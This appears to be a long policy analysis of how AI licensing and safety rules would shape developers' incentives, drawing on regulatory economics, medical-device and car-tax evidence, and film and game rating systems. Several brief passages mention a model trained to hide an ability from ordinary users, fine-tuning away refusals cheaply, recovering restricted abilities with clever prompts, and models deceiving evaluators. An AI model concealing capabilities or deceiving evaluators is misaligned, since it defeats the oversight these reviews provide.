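A frontier developer often sells its model to a specialist company, which adapts it for medicine, law or some other use. Rules for particular uses, which IBM favoured in 2023, would fall largely on the specialists. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak floor placed only on the specialist can reduce safety.

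In the simplest version of their model, the developer gives the product some safety and the specialist adds more. Each pays the square of the amount it adds, so improvements become steadily more expensive. The product's revenue equals its final level of safety. With an equal split of the revenue, the results are:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
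|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a floor, the developer adds some safety because the specialist won't make up the shortfall if the developer adds none. With a floor of 0.49, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which must meet the floor or abandon the product. In the published example, the two firms also bargain over how to split the revenue, and safety again falls to 0.49.

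Safety can fall by more than the drop from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, a floor of 0.37 changes nothing, but a floor of 0.38 lowers safety to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this simple kind in which both firms get a share of the revenue has some weak floor that backfires. They also simulated almost 50,000 games in which firms chose performance as well as safety. Floors again backfired when they were just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

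In the example, setting safety floors for both firms doubles safety and raises both firms' profits. Regulation makes the specialist's promise credible, because under a voluntary agreement the specialist would gain by breaking it once the developer had done its part.

The economic model assumes that safer products earn more, so its prediction of higher profits for everyone applies to reliability much better than to catastrophic risk. It also assumes that a specialist can add safety but never remove it. In practice, a company can cheaply fine-tune away an AI model's refusals. This is another reason to regulate both companies, but the economic model doesn't capture it.

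### Rewarding firms that exceed the floor

A regulator could counter bunching at the minimum by rewarding firms that exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest among developers that apply for approval. The regulator rejects any model below the floor, pairs the rest at random, and rewards the developer of the safer model in each pair. Both models may be sold. This is an all-pay auction, in which even losers pay their bids, because developers can't recover what they spend on safety.

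Bornstein and colleagues first prove that, with only a floor, every firm that applies spends exactly enough to meet it. They then show that the reward makes firms spend more. For a firm that values the reward at *v*:

spending = cost of meeting the floor + v × F(v) − the area under F from 0 to v

Here F(*v*) is the share of participating firms that value the reward at *v* or less, which is also the chance of winning for a firm that values it at *v*. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between zero and $10 million. A firm that values the reward at $8 million has an 80% chance of winning and does best by spending $3.2 million more than the floor requires. On average, firms spend about $1.7 million more than the floor requires.

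In simulations, the contest raised compliance spending by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a floor alone. More firms take part because the possible reward makes it worth meeting a floor that would otherwise cost too much. These figures come from assumed distributions of firms' gains, so they don't predict how real developers would behave.

The proof also assumes that more spending always increases compliance. To test this, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with a growing share of people from an under-represented group. As the share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, where the remedy was already known, but nobody knows how much money it would take to stop a frontier model from deceiving its evaluators.

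A contest also requires the regulator to rank models that have passed. If one model fails on average once in 4,000 trials and another once in 2,000, the first is twice as safe. But after 3,000 trials of each, the safer model would have fewer failures only about 55% of the time. The two would tie in 26% of cases, and the less safe model would win in 19%. With that much luck in the ranking, firms would have less reason to invest in real improvements and more reason to study the test.

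The size of the reward matters too. A frontier developer would hardly notice the $10,000 tax credit that Bornstein and colleagues mention, but it might highly value the faster approval they also mention. In the earlier race, one extra week of testing cost a developer $5 million in sales and saved it $2 million. If the regulator shortened its review by a week in return, the developer would lose no sales and still save the $2 million. The regulator would have to cut that week from paperwork or queues, because a shorter safety examination would defeat the purpose.

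Governments could also reward developers that exceed the floor by buying only from them or inspecting them less often. Buying only from them works best if the government is a large customer. Fewer inspections cost little to offer, but they reduce the chance of catching a developer whose standards later slip. All of these rewards are easier to justify where the regulator can measure the extra safety. For dangers that nobody can yet measure well, raising the floor may be simpler than rewarding developers for exceeding it.

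## How firms have responded to safety floors and approval rules

No government has run a general licensing scheme for frontier models, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would behave under one. Rules on medical devices, cars and phone apps offer evidence of how firms respond to approval costs and cutoffs. AI developers have also made safety promises and delayed products without a licensing rule requiring it, which gives some evidence of whether safety wins business.

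### Competing on price and quality

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. A Class III device, the riskiest kind, generally needs clinical evidence, and approval costs its maker about $75 million on average. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and clearance costs about $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register.

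In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of medical device down a regulatory class. The study compares these types, before and after the move, with similar types whose class did not change.

| | Class III to II (12 types) | Class II to I (56 types) |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | More than doubled | Up 62%, but possibly by chance |
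| New firms | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down by 61% to 71% |

The 600% rise started from a low base. On average, each device type had attracted one new firm every ten years, and afterwards it attracted about seven. As firms competed, simple, generic devices became cheaper to use, while the more complex ones improved, and other inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often.

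The size of these effects is uncertain. An earlier version of the research found 1,000% more manufacturers and a 35% fall in procedure prices after devices moved from Class III to Class II, according to ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023). The 2025 version finds no price fall for those devices, and could link only three of its 12 device types to procedure prices. The increase in new firms is a more dependable result than the fall in prices.

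Lighter regulation probably made Class I medical devices safer because it exposed their makers to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given the makers a defence in court, which they lost when the rules were removed. Large firms, which had the most to lose, improved safety most. A later round of deregulation that left liability unchanged brought no improvement.

The study provides little evidence about releasing frontier models without review. The FDA chose lower-risk devices with long records, and Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to II tends to make it less safe if it has been on the market for less than about 30 years. No frontier model has been on the market nearly that long. The results are more relevant to how a regulator might later choose which familiar models no longer need a full review.

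### Seeking faster approval

When the FDA moved types of medical devices from Class III to the less strict Class II, applications jumped immediately. Some firms already had products waiting, and others could bring over devices they sold in Europe. Applications from the firms with the least FDA experience rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Knowing how to get approval is evidently valuable in itself, and a developer that submits several AI models a year would gain that knowledge much faster than a newcomer.

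Device makers also petition the FDA to move their products down a class. In Rogers' data, the long-run increase in patents was more than twice as large after these petitions as after moves that the FDA initiated. Firms presumably petition where they expect to gain most.

A leading AI developer would probably lose much more from waiting than from paying for the tests. The German investor article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, which is about $5.5 billion every 30 days. A 30-day review would cost the company only a fraction of that, because it could keep selling its older models.

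Suppose a new model would raise the company's revenue by 10% from its first day on sale. Waiting 30 days would then cost the company about $550 million in sales. If a competitor used that time to win 2% of its business for a year, it would lose another $1.4 billion. This second loss would largely disappear if competitors had to wait too. Both percentages are guesses, and the company would lose less profit than revenue because it would also save the cost of running the model.

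Even $550 million is hundreds of times the roughly $1 million that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderately thorough audit. On the same assumptions, finishing a week earlier would be worth about $130 million in sales to this one company, 13 times CAISI's annual allocation. So developers could afford large fees for a well-staffed regulator. The fee should be the same whether a model passes or fails, so that the regulator has no financial reason to approve it.

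The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. If the gap were three months, a 30-day review of the leader alone would cut its lead by a third, but a review of every developer would leave their order unchanged. The delay would not build up over time, because researchers could work on the next model during the review. Each release would come 30 days later than it otherwise would.

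Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model for research would delay each successor, and the delays would add up. If each model doubles the speed of research, the delay would be 45 days per successor, as calculated earlier, and the company would be six months behind after four generations.

### Designing just inside the line

The US Gas Guzzler Tax shows how precisely firms can aim at a cutoff. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon incurs a tax of $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 incurs $5,400. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, examined 1,221 ratings from 1991 to 2009 and found 150 immediately on the low-tax side of a cutoff and 99 immediately on the high-tax side. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided less than once in 1,000 times.

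This pattern did not appear among cars too efficient to owe the tax or among light trucks, which are exempt. Better-selling cars were more likely to fall on the low-tax side, probably because the manufacturer could spread the engineering cost over more of them. Lighter parts, slicker lubricants or a small spoiler can add the last tenth of a mile per gallon needed for a lower tax.

Carmakers also responded to the fuel-economy label, although no tax depended on it. The label rounds 29.49 miles per gallon down to 29 and 29.50 up to 30, and Sallee and Slemrod found evidence that firms adjusted cars to get the higher number. A simple public grade for AI model safety might have a similar effect if buyers cared about it as much as they care about fuel economy.

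Training compute is the easiest of the possible AI cutoffs to aim at. A developer could stop a run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold, and the model would be almost identical to one just above it. Safety test results are too noisy to aim at so precisely, though a developer can still get a pass by repeating the test. American carmakers must report every valid fuel test and average the results, and an AI regulator could copy that rule.

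The tax data cannot show how far an AI company would go to avoid a costly licence, since $900 is a small part of the price of a luxury car. Firms have produced more unusual designs when the incentive was larger. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers introduced a panel truck with windows and upholstered rear seats. An AI developer might reorganise a product to fit a lightly regulated category, for instance by selling the model and its tools separately.

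### Leaving the market

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how firms use personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47.2%. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

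The estimated loss is large because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so a more expensive launch also deters some that would have done well. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. An AI rule that discouraged models that looked unpromising could likewise prevent a few that would have turned out very well.

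The claim about departures is weaker. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google was clearing outdated apps from its store at the time. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable drop. The law covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected apps for comparison.

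The evidence on new apps is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. A general slowdown in the app business could still explain part of the drop. But the law clearly drove out some products. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch one.

The GDPR burdened many apps that earned very little, whereas a frontier licence would cover a few dozen models from well-funded companies. Those companies would be more likely to withhold a model from one country than to shut down. The app study is a better guide to the effects of requiring a licence from every business that adapts a frontier model, since many of those businesses would be small.

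### Advertising extra safety

Amodei argues that companies can also compete to be safer, which he calls a "race to the top". One company shows that a safety practice is workable, and others adopt it to attract staff, customers or good publicity. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice "almost without fail", but he claims a similar effect on customers only "sometimes".

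He gives no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a safety practice that had little to do with their decision, so other companies may get a false idea of what recruits want.

Competitors have copied some of Anthropic's safety commitments. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and that other leading developers followed with their own. In 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

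A company can also weaken a promise that others have copied. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards but had not published the detailed warning signs for the fourth. Anthropic told Obsolete that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy, and that its current policy described the abilities that would require the fourth level. Under a licence, the company would have had to ask a regulator to approve that change.

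Delaying a product is a more convincing sign of commitment because it costs money. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months while it studied the model's safety. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns from its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

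Anthropic delayed training by six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays "costly". But Anthropic had updated its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months, so by early December customers had missed little because of the pause.

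Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, WPXI reported. The rise may not mean that investors reward caution, because the shares joined a major stock index the same day, which forced some funds to buy them, as *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) explains. Traders were also speculating that November's sales had been strong.

Sales figures also don't show clearly whether safety affects customers' choices. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but its models had also become much more capable. A better test would be to publish a poor safety score for one of two models with similar prices and abilities, and see whether its customers left.

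### Lobbying over the rule

David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Critics of licensing often add that large developers want it to keep competitors out. Amodei replied in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many rules it has supported exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training.

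These exemptions protect small start-ups but are less help to a medium-sized company that has just crossed the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but only 0.03% from Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Duties that increased gradually with size would be fairer to growing firms and give them less reason to stop just below the cutoff.

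A large training run costs about $100 million, which is usually a bigger obstacle than a licence for a newcomer that wants to reach the frontier. Amodei accepts that the need for computing tends to concentrate economic power. A licence would raise the barrier to entry further, and the device study suggests that a complicated procedure would raise it most for firms that had never applied before.

The charge is harder to dismiss when it concerns Anthropic's closest competitors. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic wants the government to impose testing and auditing practices that it has already adopted. Competitors would have to pay for changes that cost Anthropic little. But a company that sincerely believed in those practices would also adopt them first and then ask for a law, so Anthropic's support for the law is weak evidence of its motives.

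The details of a proposal can help show whether a company wants protection. A company that did would probably ask for immunity from lawsuits and from stricter state laws. In November, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei instead proposed that compliance should not shield companies from liability and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The device study supports his position on liability. However, Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws, so legislators should judge the text that the company's lobbyists actually bring them.

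Firms divide differently over open-weight models. Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter urging the administration to protect open-source AI, and nearly every major technology company signed, including OpenAI, according to The AI Daily Brief (2026). Anthropic did not sign, possibly because restrictions on open weights would help a company that sells access to closed models, or because it worries about models that nobody can recall.

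Amodei wants developers to agree on limits to the pace of progress, but acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. When competitors agree to release new products more slowly, the agreement can protect their profits as well as the public. Legislators could reduce the benefit to profits by limiting how long the rule lasts and requiring the regulator to publish what evaluators did with the extra time.

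### Competing with unlicensed models

A foreign developer that needed no licence could keep working while American companies waited for approval. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that this would help Chinese developers less than people assume, because they learn so much from American releases. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data after its price has fallen.

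By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese models are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Suppose Chinese developers need seven months to match an American model after its release, or 13 months from the date it was ready if they have to work alone. If a review delays the release by *d* months, the American lead on the market is:

lead = 7 or 13 − d, whichever is smaller

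| Delay to the American release | Months until Chinese developers match the model | American lead on the market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 months |
| 1 month | 8 | 7 months |
| 6 months | 13 | 7 months |
| 9 months | 13 | 4 months |
| 12 months | 13 | 1 month |

On these assumptions, a 30-day review would not shorten the Americans' lead, and a delay would start to shorten it only after six months. But the calculation assumes that all the help Chinese developers get comes from released models. They can also learn from research papers, leaks and stolen secrets, which a review would not delay. If none of the help depended on releases, a one-month review would shorten the lead by a full month. The actual loss is probably between zero and one month.

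The 13-month figure is also uncertain. It comes from an IFP estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, combined with past evidence of how much models improve with more computing power. IFP had little direct evidence of how much of that advantage distillation offsets.

American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If such defences last, Chinese developers will learn less from each American release. Delaying a release will then slow them less, though they will also start from further behind. ChinaTalk doubts the defences will be enough. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a coding agent's edits and commands remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

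American customers would not necessarily switch to a Chinese model during a 30-day review, because they could keep using the previous American one. Open-weight models are a more lasting problem for licensed developers. If an open model can do the same job, a licensed developer that refuses to help with a cyberattack loses a customer without preventing much harm. But strict safeguards still protect the public where licensed models have dangerous abilities that open ones lack. Kimi K3's low score on the browser test suggests that this gap exists.

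## Film age ratings: how they work and what carries over to AI

A film age rating mostly controls who may see a film, not whether a studio may release it. An AI law could similarly open some models to everyone and reserve others for approved users. In the United States, the film industry runs the ratings itself. Britain uses a board founded by the industry, but local councils can overrule it. Australia uses a government board.

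### Three rating systems

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the big studios, owns the American film ratings and runs them through its Classification and Rating Administration (CARA). The MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require its members to submit every film they release in American cinemas. Other producers can choose whether to submit a film, and can turn down the rating they get.

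CARA's raters are parents with no other connection to the entertainment industry, and each must have a child aged five to 15 when they join. They watch the finished film, vote, discuss it, and settle on the rating they think most American parents would choose, considering violence, sex, nudity, language, drug use and mature themes. G films are for everyone, while PG and PG-13 are warnings to parents. Children under 17 must be with a parent or guardian to see an R-rated film, and nobody aged 17 or under may see an NC-17 film. Cinemas have agreed to apply these limits, and no law requires them to. The MPA can revoke a rating, suspend a distributor from the system for up to 90 days, or sue anyone who uses its trademarked symbols without permission.

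According to the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), the film industry set it up under an earlier name in 1912, when councils had begun to impose widely varying standards. Its staff consider a film's context, tone and likely effect on the audience. Councils still license cinemas and must normally require them to follow the board's age limits, as the Independent Cinema Office explains. But a council can overrule the board in either direction. The BBFC says some councils gave *Spider-Man* a lower rating than its own 12, and Westminster banned *Crash*. By contrast, most videos and DVDs have needed a classification since the Video Recordings Act 1984, and selling one without it is a crime.

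In Australia, nearly every film and computer game needs a classification before anyone can legally distribute it, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement for Classification Services* (2025). The government appoints Classification Board members to broadly represent the community, for no more than seven years (Classification Board, 2025). They assess themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity, and rate the impact from "very mild" (G) to "high" (R 18+). The board can also refuse to classify a work, which makes it illegal to sell. State and territory police enforce its decisions.

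Applicants pay in all three countries. The American fees come from CARA's *Submit a film* and the British fees from the BBFC's *2026 Fee Tariff*. The Australian deadline comes from an older report by the Parliament of Australia, and the review fee from the government's Australian Classification website.

| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a feature film | $2,675 to $27,800, depending mainly on its budget | £775 to £2,764 in cinemas, depending on the number of venues | Set by regulation, mainly to recover costs |
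| Usual time | One or two days after the screening | Three days | Up to 20 business days |
| Appeal | Two-thirds of an appeals board must find the rating "clearly erroneous" | Separate appeal for videos, within 42 days; councils can overrule cinema ratings | Separate review board, within 30 days, for A$10,000 |

The BBFC also charges 50% extra for a next-day rating. An AI regulator could not safely offer the same service, because a rushed evaluation would leave out tests.

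Appeals against American film ratings have a competition problem that an AI regulator should avoid. The appeals board consists largely of people from studios and cinema chains, so a distributor may have to persuade its rivals. Members must step aside if their own company has an interest in the film, but a studio releasing a competing film the same weekend could also gain if the appeal fails.

### How studios compete for a rating

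Studios usually decide which audience they want before filming starts. CARA has a liaison who advises filmmakers from the script stage, and the BBFC reads scripts for £12.29 a page. If an American film gets a stricter rating than its distributor wanted, a senior rater explains how to reach the target, and the distributor can resubmit an edited version at no extra charge.

Some of the rules are precise enough that filmmakers can edit a film to meet them. A PG-13 film may use one of the harsher sexual swear words once, as an expletive. A second use means an R, unless two-thirds of the raters vote to make an exception. Removing one word is much easier than what carmakers had to do to gain the last tenth of a mile per gallon.

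The MPA rated *The King's Speech* R in 2010 because the future George VI swears during speech therapy. The film's American distributor later muted some of the words and released a PG-13 version. The MPA waived its usual rule that the first version must leave cinemas for 90 days before one with a different rating appears, which is meant to keep the public from confusing the two. Britain's BBFC first rated the film 15, but after the distributor objected, it lowered the rating to 12A, which admits younger children with an adult. It required no cuts, so the two boards disagreed about how the same swearing would affect a 12-year-old.

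Few American distributors appeal their films' ratings. CARA rates 500 to 600 films a year and usually hears fewer than five appeals, according to the Motion Picture Association's *CARA Appeals Board Upholds ‘R’ Rating for “The 4:30 Movie”* (2024). *The 4:30 Movie* lost its appeal against an R rating, while CARA announced that Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City* had won its appeal in 2023. Appeals are probably rare mainly because distributors can resubmit a film for free. Cutting a scene is also more certain to work than persuading two-thirds of the appeals board.

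In 2012, the distributor of the documentary *Bully* appealed against an R rating for swearing and lost by one vote. It released the film unrated in a handful of cinemas, then cut some of the swearing and got a PG-13, all within a few weeks. A key scene still contained more swearing than the basic PG-13 rule allows. Ratings are voluntary, but most cinemas prefer rated films, so an unrated release usually reaches fewer people. For anyone who needs the big cinema chains, a rating works a little like a licence.

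The choice of audience affects revenue much more than a single word does. In *Does Hollywood Make Too Many R-Rated Movies?*, De Vany and Walls (2002) studied about 2,000 films released between 1985 and 1996, around half of them rated R. Because a few enormous hits distort the average, De Vany and Walls compared the whole spread of results. Roughly, one rating beats another if its films are more likely to exceed any given figure, whether $1 million or $100 million. G, PG and PG-13 films beat R-rated films on revenue, profit and return on cost. De Vany and Walls concluded that Hollywood made too many R-rated films.

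Ravid and Basuroy (2004), in *Managerial Objectives, the R-Rating Puzzle, and the Production of Violent Films*, found that very violent films earned no higher return than others, but had higher revenue and were less likely to lose money. This may be why executives made them, since a flop could get an executive fired. Films with different ratings, such as a war drama and a cartoon, also differ in many other ways, so a gap in revenue may not be due to the rating. Palsson, Price and Shores (2013), in *Ratings and Revenues*, partly addressed this by adjusting for the amount of sex, violence and swearing in each film, and still found that an R reduced box-office revenue compared with a PG-13.

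If a law sorted AI models into tiers, developers would likewise aim for the tier with the most customers. This could be useful, because a company that wanted to sell to everyone would have a commercial reason to remove hacking ability from its public model. But unlike a studio that cuts a word from a film, the developer might leave the ability in place and only train the model not to show it to ordinary users.

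### Standards that loosen over time

Thompson and Yokota (2004), in *Violence, Sex and Profanity in Films*, looked at whether each rating had kept the same meaning over time. They compared the ratings of about 1,900 films released from 1992 to 2003 with detailed content scores from two review services for parents. Violence had increased in PG and PG-13 films, sex in PG, PG-13 and R films, and swearing in PG-13 and R films. The reviewers themselves may have grown more tolerant over those years, in which case the real change was larger.

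In *Gun Violence Trends in Movies*, Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues (2013) found that gun violence in popular PG-13 films had also risen, more than tripling since 1985, the year after the category began. By 2012 these films contained more gun violence than R-rated ones.

I would not call this a plain failure of the system, since CARA's stated aim is to reflect the current values of American parents. If parents mind swearing less than they used to, a looser standard is correct. The BBFC changes its standards openly, after asking the public. For instance, the BBFC's *Our new classification guidelines are here* (2024) reports that audiences were comfortable with somewhat looser rules for trailers.

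An AI safety requirement should not move in this way. Film ratings can follow parents' changing views on swearing, but a pathogen stays just as lethal when public opinion changes. Standards can also drift if evaluators compare each new model with recent ones. To prevent this, a regulator could keep a few old models and their test results, and check each year that its evaluators would still reach the same decisions about them.

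### Whether cinemas and shops enforce the limits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, tested enforcement by sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy tickets, discs and games meant for older customers. The table gives the share who succeeded.

| Product | Early test | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket for an R-rated film | 46% (2000) | 24% |
| R-rated film on DVD | 81% (2003) | 30% |
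| Music with a parental advisory label | 85% (2000) | 47% |
| Game rated M, for ages 17 and over | 85% (2000) | 13% |

Game shops improved most, even though no federal law banned these sales. The FTC repeatedly ran the tests and published the results, which gave the industry a reason to train its staff. An AI regulator could copy the method cheaply by sending testers with false credentials to companies that resell restricted models.

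The results are old and mostly concern in-person sales. Online sales are harder to police. The Classification Board (2026) lists limits on online enforcement among the risks in its plan for 2026–27.

### Rating hundreds of thousands of games

The Classification Board made only 829 of Australia's 405,659 classification decisions in 2024–25, according to its paper on fees (Classification Board, 2025). A tool from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which rates online games from their developers' answers to a questionnaire, made 394,619. The rest came from tools used by streaming services and from people accredited to classify films and games.

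The board and its delegates checked 4,621 (1.2%) of the IARC ratings and changed 83% of those. Many changes affected only the consumer advice, but 1,892 games (41% of those checked) got a higher rating. The checkers deliberately picked risky games, such as shooters and simulated gambling, so the 41% can't be generalized to all the ratings. The checks show only that at least 0.5% of the year's ratings were too low.

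Companies sometimes rate their own content too strictly. The board changed 32 of the 46 Netflix ratings it examined closely, lowering eight of them and raising only two.

If every business that adapted a frontier model needed an application licence, a regulator would probably have to rely on self-assessment too. It should check a targeted sample of the assessments, to catch the most errors for the money, and a random sample, to estimate how common errors are. Self-assessment would suit the frontier models themselves poorly, because they are few enough to examine individually and dangerous enough that one wrong answer on a questionnaire could have serious consequences.

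### The hidden scenes in San Andreas

Rockstar Games released *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in October 2004 with an M rating from the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the American games industry's rating body. ESRB raters relied on a questionnaire and on footage that the publisher chose, and did not play games from start to finish. Rockstar had disabled a sexual minigame before release but left it on the disc, and the raters never saw it.

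In June 2005, Patrick Wildenborg, a Dutch programmer, published a small modification called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the scenes in the PC version. At first, Rockstar blamed hackers. Players then unlocked the same scenes on the PlayStation 2, which proved that Rockstar had shipped them.

On 20 July the ESRB changed the rating to Adults Only, which raised the age limit from 17 to 18. The big American retailers did not stock Adults Only games, so they pulled the game from their shelves. Take-Two, Rockstar's parent company, had to make a clean version, and returned copies cost it roughly $25 million. Australia revoked the game's classification, which made the original version illegal to sell there. According to its section titles (Australian Government, 2017), the Australian act has separate provisions for modified works and for works later found to contain contentious material.

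The ESRB then required publishers to disclose all relevant content on a disc, including material players could not normally reach. This was a sensible remedy because Rockstar knew what it had left on the disc. An AI developer may not know what its model can do until a user discovers it. Disclosure rules would catch a company that hid a bad test result, but they wouldn't reveal capabilities that nobody has found yet.

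Rockstar could also delete the scenes and confirm they were gone, whereas AI developers have no equally reliable way to remove one ability from a trained model. Anthropic's Fable 5 resembled the first version of *San Andreas* more than the corrected one, because its safeguards blocked the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 without removing them.

### Instagram's use of "PG-13"

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that Instagram's accounts for teenagers would be "guided by the PG-13 rating". The MPA objected the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. It argued that the wording could erode trust in film ratings (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*), and its letter called Meta's claim "literally false and highly misleading" (Engadget, *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13*).

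Meta softened the wording in December and settled with the Motion Picture Association (MPA) on 31 March 2026. The MPA's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) sets out the terms. From 15 April, Meta would substantially reduce its references to PG-13 and add a disclaimer that the MPA neither rates content on Instagram nor endorses its settings, but it did not have to change what teenagers see.

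Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* calls the dispute silly and accepts that a familiar label made some sense for explaining the accounts to parents. Meta says it rigorously compared its policies with the criteria for films. But parents who trust a PG-13 rating are also relying on a group of people having watched the entire film before release, which nobody can do for a stream of new posts.

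A chatbot is more like Instagram than a film, because a conversation does not exist until someone starts it. A developer could honestly use "PG-13 chatbot" to describe its aims, but it could not promise that anyone had checked every answer. The MPA could object to Meta's wording because the MPA owns the trademark. An AI regulator would need similar control over terms such as "licensed" or "government tested", or companies could use them to describe their own tests.

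### Tiered access for AI models

Anthropic used tiered access when it limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations and sold Fable 5 to the public. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define such tiers for all AI systems.

| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
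| 2 | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Open or restricted |
| 3 | The most capable systems and the highest-stakes work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not available to download |

A system's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, its intended use and its safety record. The system would get the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a developer could not get a powerful model into tier 1 by calling it educational. An agent of modest ability could also end up in tier 3 if it worked for long periods without supervision. The American film rules are more lenient, since a mature theme alone cannot raise a film's rating above PG-13.

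Toh and Jain put systems "at or near the frontier" in tier 3. Read literally, this would take the leading public models away from ordinary customers, most of whom use them for harmless work. Restricting particular abilities, such as hacking, would affect the public much less. Film distributors do something similar when they show one cut in cinemas and sell a stronger one to adults. However, users may be able to recover a model's restricted abilities with a clever prompt, which is not possible with scenes cut from a film.

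Checking eligibility would also be harder for an AI company than for a cinema. A cinema clerk can read a customer's age on an ID card, but no document records what an AI customer intends to do. The company can verify the customer's name and employer, and can partly make up for not knowing their intent by logging use and withdrawing access, which a cinema can't do after the film has ended.

Cloud and app platforms could enforce licensing, as cinemas enforce film ratings, by refusing to host unlicensed models. As with films, a few large distributors would make the rule effective without an inspector at every developer. But platforms can't control weights that people run on their own machines. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from an open Meta model for less than $200 of computing, so an evaluation of the original may be a poor guide to the copies in use.

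### Where the comparison fails

Review before release is far easier for films than for AI models. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, and evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of them.

| | Film in the American system | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's task | Watch the whole film | Sample the model's behaviour for weeks or months |
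| Cost of review | $27,800 for a film costing more than $75 million, under 0.04% of the budget | About $1 million for a moderately thorough audit, or 1% of a $100 million training run |
| Outside checks | Anyone with a ticket can see what the raters saw | Few outsiders can test the model without its safeguards |
| Changes after review | Every copy must match the rated one | Developers update the model, and users add tools and instructions |

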